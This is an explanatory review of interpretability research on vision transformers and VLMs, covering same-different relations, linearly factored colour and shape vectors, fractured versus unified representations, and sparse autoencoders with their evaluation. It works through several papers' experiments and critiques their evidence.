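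In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) made four sets of images, each image showing two objects on a white background. They fine-tuned networks on one set and tested them on new objects from all four. The table gives the median accuracy, in per cent, of a ViT-B/16 that started from CLIP's weights. Random guessing would score 50%.

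| Trained on | Squiggles | Handwritten characters | Coloured, textured shapes | Photographed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Handwritten characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Coloured, textured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographed objects | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

The network trained on coloured shapes was perfect on photographs and no better than guessing on squiggles. In its training images, mismatched objects differed in shape, colour and texture all at once, so comparing colours was enough. When two objects shared colour and texture but not shape, this network answered "same" 89% of the time, compared with 2% for a version trained on plain grey shapes. All squiggles have the same colour, so a network that relies on colour would answer "same" for every pair. Reliance on colour can't be the whole explanation, because the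 network trained on coloured shapes also did almost perfectly on grey ones. But the results suggest that it learned a narrower relation, closer to "same colour and texture", rather than no relation at all.

ViTs trained on squiggles had only shape to compare, and what they learned transferred to almost all the other image types tested. CLIP-based ViTs also scored 80% to 90% on realistic renderings of 3D objects, even though two copies of the same object were shown at different angles and so did not match pixel for pixel. The starting weights mattered, since ViTs trained from scratch on squiggles did no better than chance. Luck also played a part, as one in five of the squiggle-trained ViTs generalised much less well.

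### Encoding objects, then comparing them

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, used two tasks to study how such networks make the comparison internally. In the discrimination task, an image contains two objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and the answer is "same" only if both properties match. In the relational match-to-sample task, an image contains two pairs of objects, and the network must determine whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is "same" if both pairs match, as with two red squares and two blue circles, or if neither pair does. It is "different" if only one pair matches. Children under six struggle with this task, which requires comparing the results of two comparisons. It is much easier for a network that has a code for "same" itself.

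ViTs that started from CLIP or DINOv2 reached at least 97% accuracy on both tasks. In the first layers of the CLIP model, the patches of an object attended mainly to one another. Lepori and colleagues call this the perceptual stage. In the relational stage that followed, attention between the two objects of a pair peaked at layer 6 in the discrimination task and at layer 5 in match-to-sample, where attention between the pairs peaked later. The architecture doesn't guarantee this sequence, since it didn't appear in a ViT trained from scratch on discrimination or in a model pretrained with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, on match-to-sample.

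Attention patterns show only where information could flow, so the researchers also intervened on the model's activations. They used distributed alignment search, which learns from the results of interventions, to find one group of directions for colour and another for shape. If an image shows a red square and a blue square, copying the colour part of a red object's activation into the blue square's should change the model's answer to "same" without changing the shape. This worked in the early layers, so the model encodes the two properties separately. From layer 5 onwards it worked no better than chance, presumably because the model had already compared the objects.

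The next experiment tested whether the comparison depends on familiar contents. The researchers replaced the colour or shape part of both objects with new vectors, either identical or different, and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly. It did so most often when the new vectors were sums of two real ones, less often for blends of two real ones, rarely when the researchers drew each entry from the range seen in real activations, and never for random noise. The model therefore hasn't just memorised a list of matching objects, but it doesn't have a test of equality that works for all vectors either. The failure with noise is the weakest part of this evidence, because noise vectors put the network into a state that no image would produce.

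The match-to-sample task can directly test whether a model represents "same" abstractly. Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict from a pair's activations whether the two objects matched. The probe was almost perfectly accurate from layer 5 onwards. They then added the probe's direction for "different" to the activations of a matching pair. At layer 5, this made the model answer as if the pair were mismatched, whatever its colours and shapes. Adding the direction for "same" to a matching pair had little effect, so disturbing the activations doesn't by itself explain the change.

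In later layers the probe stayed accurate but the intervention stopped working. Similarly, the count in Huang and Chang's ViT could still be decoded from patches that no longer affected the answer. The intervention worked in the DINOv2 model but not in models with other pretraining. These results are good evidence that some ViTs represent the relation separately from the objects. A stricter test would find the direction with one set of colours and shapes and apply it to pairs made from a different set.

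Lepori and colleagues also trained ViTs from scratch on a limited set of colour-shape combinations, adding one or both of two losses. One encouraged layer 3 to represent shape in one part of the activation and colour in the rest. The other encouraged attention within objects in early layers and between objects in later ones. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on combinations that were not in the training images.

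| Extra loss | Discrimination | Match-to-sample |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| Separate colour and shape | 86.1 | 54.1 |
| Staged attention | 92.3 | 50.1 |
| Both | – | 77.4 |

Either loss alone helped with the simple task, but the network could learn the harder one only with both. The researchers also found a correlation across pretrained models, but this experiment is stronger evidence because they controlled the cause. It shows that separate properties and staged comparison help a network learn relations, though a network could still solve such tasks another way.

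### One vector per attribute

Keeping colour and shape in separate directions is a form of linear factoring. An activation is linearly factored if it is a sum of one vector for each attribute:

z = u_colour + u_shape

In both made-up layouts below, changing red to blue adds (2, 0). Changing a square to a circle adds (0, 1) in the rectangular layout and (2, 1) in the slanted one.

| Object | Rectangle | Slanted layout |
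|---|---|---|
| Red square | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Blue square | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Red circle | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Blue circle | (2, 1) | (4, 1) |

Factoring makes the activations for new combinations predictable. In either layout, the activation for a blue circle equals the activation for a blue square plus that for a red circle minus that for a red square. Sixteen vectors, one for each colour and each shape, are enough to describe all 64 combinations of eight colours and eight shapes.

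Researchers can estimate the vector for "red" by subtracting the overall mean from every activation and averaging the results for all red objects. Such averages can be computed for any network, so they don't show that it has recombinable parts. Researchers also need to test whether adding an object's colour and shape vectors to the overall mean reconstructs its original activation. For example, suppose a network encodes red squares and blue circles as 1, and red circles and blue squares as −1. Every colour and shape average is then 0, so the sums explain none of the variation.

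Factoring also doesn't solve the binding problem, because the sum of a scene's features is the same whichever colour goes with which shape. The code has to distinguish the objects in some other way, for example with separate vectors for "red on the left" and "red on the right".

### Why recombination might require right angles

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue that reliable recombination requires linear factoring, with the vectors for different attributes at right angles. Their proof assumes a frozen encoder, attributes with two values each, and a linear readout for each attribute, trained by gradient descent on the usual classification loss. With k attributes, the training set can contain either any 2^(k−1) + 1 of the 2^k combinations, or one combination plus the k others that differ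 from it in a single attribute. With two colours and two shapes, both rules allow any three of the four combinations.

They set three requirements:

- Divisibility: for every combination, some activation exists that the readouts would label correctly.
- Transferability: readouts trained on any allowed set are right about all combinations.
- Stability: readouts trained on different allowed sets give every image the same probabilities.

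The proof starts from the known result that, when a flat boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent moves the readout towards the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest examples. If every allowed set has to lead to the same predictions, all training examples must lie the same distance from that boundary. The colour score is then the same for a red square and a red circle, so changing the shape doesn't affect it. Changing an attribute therefore always adds the same vector, which gives linear factoring. The weights of the colour readout point along the vector that a change of colour adds. The vector that a change of shape adds must be at right angles to those weights, because it doesn't change the colour score.

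In the slanted layout, a colour readout can mislabel a combination it wasn't trained on. Suppose it trains on the red square, the red circle and the blue circle. The closest examples of different colours are the red circle at (2, 1) and the blue circle at (4, 1), so the boundary is the vertical line through 3. The blue square, at 2, falls on the red side, so the readout labels it red. In the rectangle, the same training puts the boundary at 1, and the readout labels the blue square correctly. Both layouts are perfectly additive and have a parallelism score of 1, so the different results come from the angle between the colour and shape directions.

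However, a slight slant does not cause this problem. If changing a square to a circle added (0.2, 1), readouts for colour and shape trained on any three objects would still label the fourth correctly. The boundaries would shift a little depending on the training set, so the layout would fail only the stability requirement. The word "requires" in the paper's title is therefore justified only if probabilities must be identical across training sets, since correct answers alone allow some deviation. Uselis and colleagues describe stability as an idealisation that may hold only approximately in practice.

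They then measured how closely encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families meet the conditions, using three image collections with labelled attributes such as shape, size and position. The trained encoders were only partly additive. Within the directions that linear probes used, sums of attribute vectors explained 40% to 60% of the variation, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Vectors for different attributes were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder.

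When the researchers trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others, the probes were more accurate for encoders with more additive activations. This correlation fits the theory, but it could also arise if better training improves both additivity and accuracy without one causing the other.

### Colour and shape vectors in VLMs

*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether VLMs use vectors of this kind. It computed the vectors in two ways from the visual tokens that enter the language models of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2.5-8B and Gemma 3 12B. One method, the centroid, averages the tokens of a coloured shape over many positions and subtracts the overall average. The other uses the direction a probe learns for detecting the colour or the coloured shape.

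To turn red into blue, they changed every visual token h to

h′ = h − (h·v_red)v_red + (h·v_red)v_blue

where each v is a vector of length 1. This moves whatever lies along the red direction onto the blue one, so tokens without a red component stay as they were. The researchers took the vectors from artificial images with one shade per colour, then tried them on 60 photographs. Steering succeeded if the model named the new colour.

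They also made vectors for 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes. If each vector is the sum of a colour part and a shape part, the vectors should vary along only 5 + 5 = 10 directions, so a third method reduced the probe directions to their ten main components. On artificial images with several objects, steering counted as successful only if the model reported the new object, stopped reporting the old one and left a third object unchanged.

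| Steering success | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour in photographs, probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Colour in photographs, reduced probe | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Colour in photographs, centroid | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Colour and shape, probe | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Colour and shape, reduced probe | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| Colour and shape, centroid | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |

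The centroid results for photographs are strong evidence of a reusable colour code, because one vector worked across real objects, lighting and shades that weren't used to make it. The probe results show again that a direction can be good for decoding but almost useless for steering. Removing the components that don't fit an additive code improved the probes in every case, which suggests that the models' code is at least roughly additive. InternVL's low scores for coloured shapes show that this holds less well in some cases.

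The 36 vectors were more similar when two objects shared a colour or a shape, largely regardless of which colour or shape it was. An additive code would produce this pattern, because objects with a common feature have a common term in their sums. Such a code also prevents the vectors for similar objects from being at right angles, and Savietto and colleagues propose that this overlap causes errors.

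They tested the proposal with images of 2 to 40 coloured shapes, asking whether a particular one, such as a purple heart, was present. For each image they found the distractor whose vector was most similar to the target's. Accuracy fell as this similarity rose, with correlations between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent. When the target was present, the models' typical error was to miss it. When it was absent, they tended to report a purple heart if the image contained, for example, a purple star and a blue heart.

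These correlations look stronger than they are, because Savietto and colleagues calculated them from averages over groups of images, which removes most of the noise. The similarity depends mainly on whether objects share a feature, so counting shared features might predict errors about as well. Images with more distractors are also more likely to contain a similar one, so crowding could explain part of the trend.

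A second task gives better evidence because it tests a rival explanation. The models had to choose which of 4 to 12 coloured squares was closest to a given colour. Similarity between colour vectors correlated with the models' confidence at 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for distance on a standard colour wheel. The two measures predicted the models' choices about equally well. The colour vectors therefore contain information about the models' uncertainty that the colour wheel lacks. To show that overlap causes the errors, researchers would have to move the vectors apart and check whether accuracy improves.

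### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

The evidence so far suggests that gradient descent, the standard method of training, can produce reusable parts. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that it often doesn't, even when a network's outputs are perfect. Their argument has five steps:

1. Two networks can give the same output for every input and compute it in very different ways.
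2. Some of these ways are better organised. In a unified factored representation, each concept has one mechanism that the network reuses wherever the concept applies, and independent concepts don't interfere. In a fractured entangled representation, the network has separate mechanisms for the same concept in different contexts, and unrelated concepts affect one another.
3. Conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured and entangled representations.
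4. Such representations make it harder to generalise where data are sparse, to produce new variations and to keep learning.
5. Large models come from the same kind of training, so they may have the same problem, and better performance doesn't show that scaling has removed it.

The main evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single image. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates x and y and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the full image, and recording one neuron's activation at every pixel produces an image of what that neuron computes.

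Kumar and colleagues started with a skull-drawing network from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing their favourites while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that generated them. The researchers converted this network into ordinary layers without changing its computation. They then gave a second network the same layers with random starting weights and trained it on the skull image by gradient descent, until the two networks drew skulls that look identical.

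In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers. This is easy to build in, because a neuron that computes exp(−x²) gives the same value on both sides of the image, as does anything that depends on x only through that neuron. The trained network's neurons show irregular patterns, and the two halves of the image match only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or close one eye, while in the trained network it distorted the skull in ways with no obvious meaning.

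One objection is that single neurons may be the wrong units to examine, since a trained network could hold orderly features in directions that combine many neurons. Kumar and colleagues looked at the main directions of variation instead, and also changed the weights along random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, while the evolved one produced meaningful variations.

These experiments establish the first step and give a clear example of the second. They support the third less firmly, because the networks differ in more than whether they were trained by gradient descent. People selected the evolved images over many generations, symmetry appeared long before the skull, and the network gained connections as the picture developed. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same evolutionary algorithm produced more bloated networks when given a Picbreeder image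 as a fixed target. This suggests the fixed target matters more than the algorithm.

The weight changes are indirect evidence for the fourth step. A more direct test would be to train both networks to draw a new face and compare how quickly they learn.

### From drawings to large models

A network that learns one picture may be a poor guide to a model trained on millions. Training on a single skull does little to favor a symmetric representation, because the network can fit each half separately without penalty. With many different skulls, a shared mechanism might be the easier solution. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data could unify a network's representations, but point out that it might instead just produce more fragments that cover more cases.

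Their examples from large models are mostly about behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, an error GPT-4 no longer made. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. These examples are consistent with separate mechanisms for separate contexts, but a model could also have one mechanism for adding thumbs and draw ape hands badly. Correct answers wouldn't rule out separate mechanisms either, since the hypothesis allows a fractured network to answer everything correctly.

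Studies of internal mechanisms are more relevant. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. The model tracked the board with many rules for particular squares, although one general rule would have been enough.

Later experiments examined whether fracture is unavoidable. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, trained image-drawing networks with gradient descent and repeatedly removed near-duplicate neurons. The remaining neurons showed clearer symmetry, but the result depended strongly on the number of layers. The researchers scored the networks by the share of weights that could change while a VLM still recognised the picture. Networks reduced to the same number of weights by three standard methods scored zero. However, the score measures robustness more than reusable parts,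 because it also counts weights that hardly affect the image.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human users with VLMs. Changing the weights of a resulting network that generated a skull image usually left the skull recognisable, but didn't control features such as the eyes or mouth separately. Open-ended selection can therefore reduce fracture without producing a neatly factored network.

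Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training objective instead. A second network tries to squeeze the main network's activations through a layer of only two or four units and rebuild them, and the main network minimises

loss = task error + λ × rebuilding error

Regular activations are easier to compress, so the extra term favours them. Networks trained this way to draw a butterfly had more symmetric neurons, although the result varied with the random starting weights. Gradient descent can therefore find more orderly solutions when the training objective rewards them.

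Sheppard and colleagues also tested a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, training it on half of the 9,312 possible problems. With a standard penalty on large weights, it took a median of 98,000 training steps to reach 99% accuracy on the other half. Adding the compression term to its attention weights reduced the median to 8,000. In some versions, a compressing network with fixed random weights also reduced it, to 33,000 or 41,000. Part of the benefit may therefore come from limiting how much activations can vary, rather than from learning what regular activations look like. The experiment extends the idea beyond drawing, but only in a small model.

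The colour vectors in VLMs, which are much larger networks, count against a strong version of the hypothesis. If a model had an unrelated code for red in every kind of object, one vector could not change the colour of so many. But a shared direction doesn't prove a shared mechanism, because separate groups of weights could detect red in flowers and in cars and write their results along the same direction. Researchers could test this by disabling the weights that detect red in flowers and checking whether the model still detects red in cars.

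## Separating activations into features with sparse autoencoders

Researchers found the colour and shape directions in VLMs using images with known colours and shapes. This method finds only properties that researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels because it learns a large dictionary of directions from the activations themselves and represents each activation as a combination of a few of them. Researchers then examine the images whose activations use each direction to infer what property it might represent.

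### Neurons, directions and superposition

The simplest candidate for a unit that carries one property is a neuron, a single entry of an activation. CLIP's Spider-Man neuron comes close to carrying just one. But AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such a neuron is called polysemantic because it responds to several unrelated properties. When it is active, a researcher can't tell which property is present, and switching it off could affect all of them.

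One cause of polysemantic neurons is that networks can store a property along a direction that combines several neurons. Suppose a cat produces the activation (1, 1) and a car produces (1, −1). The first neuron responds equally to both, but the sum of the two neurons distinguishes them, since it is 2 for a cat and 0 for a car. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that polysemantic neurons can arise this way even when the directions are at right angles, and that they also occur in networks with spare dimensions.

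Another cause is superposition, in which a network stores more properties than its activations have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains how this is possible when each property has its own direction. For example, three properties can share a plane if their directions are 120° apart:

sand = (1, 0)

feathers = (−0.5, 0.87)

wheels = (−0.5, −0.87)

If an image contains only feathers, its activation has a dot product of 1 with the feathers direction and −0.5 with the other two. Setting negative values to zero then correctly leaves only feathers. If sand and feathers are both present, each scores only 0.5, and if all three properties are present, the vectors cancel out and the activation is zero. Superposition therefore works only when few properties are present at once.

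The linear representation hypothesis, in its weaker form, is that a direction carries a property and the distance along it gives the property's strength. SAE research usually relies on a stronger form. In a blog post about their DINOv2 research, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, define it as the claim that an activation e with p entries is a sum

e = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

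in which each d is a direction of length 1, and which meets three conditions:

- there are many more directions than dimensions (m is much larger than p)
- any two directions are nearly at right angles
- only a few of the strengths z are above zero for any one activation.

Probes and steering can support the weaker form by showing that a property has a direction, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that this isn't evidence for the stronger form, in which the network packs in more directions than dimensions. Directions also don't have to be at right angles for a probe to read a property. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation* (2026) gives an example in which the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap. If "cat" is (1, 0) and "happy" is (0.6, 0.8), a probe with weights (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". When there are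 more directions than dimensions, probes can't correct exactly for the overlaps for every property, so the overlaps need to be small.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a dictionary could meet all three conditions without its directions matching any concept that a person would recognise.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to recover the directions and strengths from the activations alone. It has an encoder, which computes the strengths z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

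z = σ(W_enc(e − b) + b_enc)

e ≈ W_dec z + b

The vector b is a baseline activation that the SAE subtracts before encoding and adds back after decoding. Each dictionary entry has a row of W_enc, which determines when the entry is active, and a column of W_dec, which is the entry's direction. The function σ is often ReLU.

Suppose an SAE has learned the directions for sand, feathers and wheels as both the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec, with b = (3, 1) and b_enc = 0. For the activation e = (2, 2.74), the encoder subtracts b to get (−1, 1.74). The dot products with the three directions are about −1, 2 and −1, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so z = (0, 2, 0), which means that only the feathers feature is active, at strength 2. The decoder adds twice the feathers direction to b and returns (2, 2.74).

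Other codes would rebuild this activation equally well. The three directions add up to zero, so z = (1, 3, 1) gives exactly the same result. Training favours the simpler code by minimising

loss = |e − ê|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

where ê is the rebuilt activation. The strengths add up to 2 in the first code and 5 in the second. Another kind of SAE, called TopK, has no such penalty and keeps only the K largest strengths.

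Without a sparsity constraint, a large SAE could reconstruct activations perfectly by copying the neurons. For an activation of 768 numbers, 1,536 entries would be enough, with one for each neuron's positive values and another for its negative values. Each entry would be as polysemantic as the neuron it copied. The constraint prevents this, but it makes the SAE produce a sparse description whether or not the network uses one. Fel and colleagues also warn that ordinary SAEs find different features when researchers repeat the training.

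### Features that nobody had labelled

Unlike a probe, an SAE can suggest properties for which no labelled images exist. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 24,576 entries on layer 11 of two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2. They then looked at the image patches that activated each entry most strongly.

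One CLIP feature responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responded to crashed cars, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. Few researchers would have thought to train a probe for "accident". The feature's response to cartoons as well as real crashes suggests that it represents the concept across visual styles.

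Stevens and colleagues found no comparable features in DINOv2. The entry that best matched the Brazilian images responded most strongly to lamps in ImageNet. They conclude that learning from captions leads CLIP to group images by meaning, which is plausible, since captions can use the same word for a photograph and a cartoon of a crash. But the models were also trained on different images, and DINOv2 might represent accidents with a combination of entries instead of a single one. The SAE is most useful here as a source of hypotheses. Researchers could label images of accidents, train a probe to detect them from DINOv2's activations on photographs, and test it on cartoons.

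### A dictionary of 32,000 concepts in DINOv2

For *Into the Rabbit Hull*, the conference paper behind the blog post, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with a dictionary of 32,000 entries on a DINOv2 vision transformer's activations, using 1.4 million images. The transformer has 261 tokens per image: 256 patches, the CLS token and four registers, which are extra tokens not tied to any patch. The SAE used eight active entries per token and explained more than 88% of the variation in the activations. To make the dictionary more stable, the researchers required each entry's direction to be a weighted average of real activations.

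They call the entries concepts and studied which of them matter for different tasks. For each task they had a linear readout with weights w. Leaving out the constant, the dictionary splits the readout's score into one contribution per concept:

w·e ≈ z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + … + z_m(w·d_m)

Classifying images drew on a wide range of concepts. The 50 most important concepts for outlining objects were all active along borders, such as the edges of animals' ears or towers. The main concepts for judging distance fell into three groups, which responded to perspective lines, shadows and changes in fine texture. The researchers identified these groups by altering images, for example by blurring away the shadows, and measuring which concepts changed.

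The readouts are additions to DINOv2, so these results don't show which concepts its own layers use.

In classification, many ImageNet classes have one important concept that is active on the object and another that is active everywhere else. For rabbits, the second concept might cover the grass and the sky. It disappears when Fel and colleagues mask out the object, so it isn't just detecting background. They call these "Elsewhere" concepts and suggest that they express a kind of negation, "there is a rabbit, but not here".

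They also mention a simpler possibility, that the network spreads evidence about the object across the image. Masking can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict that the concept will disappear when the rabbit is masked. The concept is inactive on the rabbit itself, which seems to favour negation, but the limit of eight active entries could also cause this. A patch on the rabbit may use all eight entries for ears and fur, leaving none for a weaker signal that there is a rabbit somewhere in the image.

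Either explanation makes heatmaps harder to interpret, because they show only where in an image a concept is active. A heatmap of an Elsewhere concept would highlight the grass, even though the rabbit activates the concept. Attention moves information between patches, so a feature can be active in one patch because of something in another.

Hundreds of concepts were active only on the registers. According to the blog post by Fel and colleagues, these concepts describe properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur or artistic style. Only one concept was specific to the CLS token.

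### Landmarks instead of independent directions

Fel and colleagues built the dictionary on the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, but its geometry led them to doubt that form. They compared the 32,000 directions with random ones and with an arrangement that spreads directions as evenly as possible. Most pairs were close to right angles, but the dictionary had more highly similar pairs than either baseline. Concepts that served the same task tended to be similar. Some pairs pointed in opposite directions, which suggests that they represent two ends of a single scale. Three concepts that encode position were weakly active almost everywhere.

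Part of this pattern could come from the SAE. Each dictionary direction is an average of real activations, and real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Their averages would vary unevenly too, even if the weights were random. Random averages of real activations would therefore be a better baseline than random directions.

Other evidence doesn't depend on the SAE. Within a single image, the patch vectors vary smoothly between a few extreme points, even after Fel and colleagues remove the information about position. To explain this, they propose the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, which describes a patch vector as a sum of several mixtures. Each mixture is made from a small set of landmarks, whose shares add up to 1. For example, a patch of rabbit might combine a mixture of animal landmarks that is mostly "rabbit", a mixture of positions that is mostly "left",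 and a mixture of distances that is mostly "near".

Under the landmark hypothesis, a concept has a maximum strength. Once the animal mixture is 100% rabbit, pushing the activation further takes it outside the range of real images, whereas the linear picture sets no limit on how far an activation can move along the rabbit direction. This could explain why steering often stops working or reverses at high strengths.

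The paper points out that attention naturally produces such sums, because each attention head outputs a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1, and the layer adds its heads' outputs. But this is true of every transformer, including untrained ones, and each layer then adds the result to the vector it received. The argument shows that the geometry is possible, not that DINOv2's concepts are organised this way.

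The empirical support is also preliminary. Straight lines between two activations leave the region where real activations lie, while paths through neighbouring activations stay inside it, but the second result is almost guaranteed because those paths are made from real activations. About ten landmarks per image reconstructed the patches as well as the SAE did, but this comparison favours the landmarks because they were fitted to each image separately, while the SAE uses one dictionary for all images. Fel and colleagues present the idea as a working hypothesis, and they prove that the final activations alone generally can't identify the separate mixtures.

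### SAEs with random parts

An SAE with tens of thousands of entries will contain some that match a recognisable property by chance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an SAE's performance depends on what it has learned.

One experiment used artificial activations, each made of 100 numbers and built from about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four kinds of SAE tested explained roughly 70% of the variation but recovered almost none of the true directions; BatchTopK, for example, found three. The fourth kind, TopK, found 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, TopK found 43% and the other three found 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while finding almost none of the directions they were built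 from.

The true directions are unknown in a real network, so the researchers compared trained SAEs with versions that had random parts. In the frozen-decoder version, the dictionary directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns. In the frozen-encoder version, random weights largely determine when each dictionary entry is active, and the directions are learned. The soft-frozen version lets each direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

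The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Sparse probing picks the single SAE entry that best distinguishes texts with some property, such as being a positive review, and measures how accurately it classifies new texts. Guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing SAE entries can change one fact about Paris, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

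| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |

The frozen-decoder SAE explained only half as much variation as the trained SAE, but in sparse probing it kept about three quarters of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. This is because sparse probing depends on when an entry is active, and the encoder was free to learn that. The frozen-encoder SAE is a stricter control for this test, and it still kept over 60% of the advantage. The best of 73,728 random entries will often track a property moderately well.

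The soft-frozen result is also weaker than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a random direction landing within 0.8 of any particular feature is vanishingly small. But a direction v that has a similarity of 0.8 with its random start r can be written as

v = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. Training can point u at a real feature, which gives v a similarity of about 0.6 with it. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so there is plenty of room for learning. When the researchers raised the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.3, sparse probing fell to 0.637 and causal editing to 0.681.

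The researchers' claim that the random versions "match" trained SAEs is too strong. Across three layers in two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, though the gaps were often small.

The evidence for vision is much more limited. Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs that others had trained on four layers of CLIP with SAEs whose weights were entirely random. They selected rarely active entries and looked at images that activated them to different degrees. Some trained entries in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They judged the images by eye and didn't score them.

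These results undermine the common argument that an SAE must have found the network's own features if it does well on standard tests. A high score is weak evidence unless it clearly exceeds the score of an SAE with random parts. The results don't show that trained SAEs find nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues describe them as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a judgment of SAEs. The same comparison could be used for individual features. For example, the case for CLIP's Brazil feature would be stronger if an equally careful search of an SAE with random parts found nothing as selective.

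### Scoring the features of vision SAEs

People can inspect a few dozen features, but not 32,000. Language-model researchers therefore use an autointerpretability score, which measures how well an AI model can describe a feature and then use the description to predict when the feature is active. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the score to images in five steps:

1. They train an SAE on the patch vectors of an image encoder.
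2. They divide each image into a four-by-four grid, and a VLM writes a caption for every square.
3. For one SAE entry, a language model receives the captions and activation strengths from five images that strongly activate it, and proposes a common concept.
4. The language model receives that concept and captions from ten other images, five strongly activating and five random, and predicts the entry's strength in every square.
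5. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths.

In one set-up, shuffling the captions reduced the average score from 0.35 to about zero, so the predictions depend on what the captions describe. But a low score could come from a bad caption as easily as from a confusing feature. If an entry responds to a subtle texture that the VLM doesn't mention, the language model can't identify it.

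In a user study, people did the same two tasks for two SAE entries, which the language model had described as "branches" and "water". Across 14 images, people's scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The agreement is encouraging, but two entries with easy names can't show that the score tracks human understanding across thousands of features.

The main experiment covered three kinds of SAE, three encoders (DINOv2, a supervised ViT and SigLIP) and three image collections. The last column of the table averages the nine results for each kind of SAE. Matching pursuit builds its code one entry at a time, each time choosing the entry that best fits the part of the activation not yet reconstructed.

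| Kind of SAE | Entries active | Variance explained | Highest similarity between two directions | Average autointerpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 50% | 93–99% | 0.21–0.31 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 90–99% | 0.75–1.00 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.84–0.99 | 0.35 |

All the SAEs reconstructed the activations well, but their autointerpretability varied widely. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that the standard metrics correlate neither with one another nor with the new score. However, their detailed results show strong correlations between three pairs of metrics, only one of them in the expected direction. The linear representation hypothesis predicts that sparser SAEs have better-separated directions, but here the sparser SAEs had directions that were more alike.

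The SAEs limit what can be concluded from these results. Each dictionary had 12,288 entries. The ReLU SAEs used about 6,000 of them at once, and the TopK SAEs about 2,500, to describe activations of at most 768 numbers, so neither description was usefully sparse. Matching pursuit SAEs were the only really sparse kind, and they also had the best average autointerpretability.

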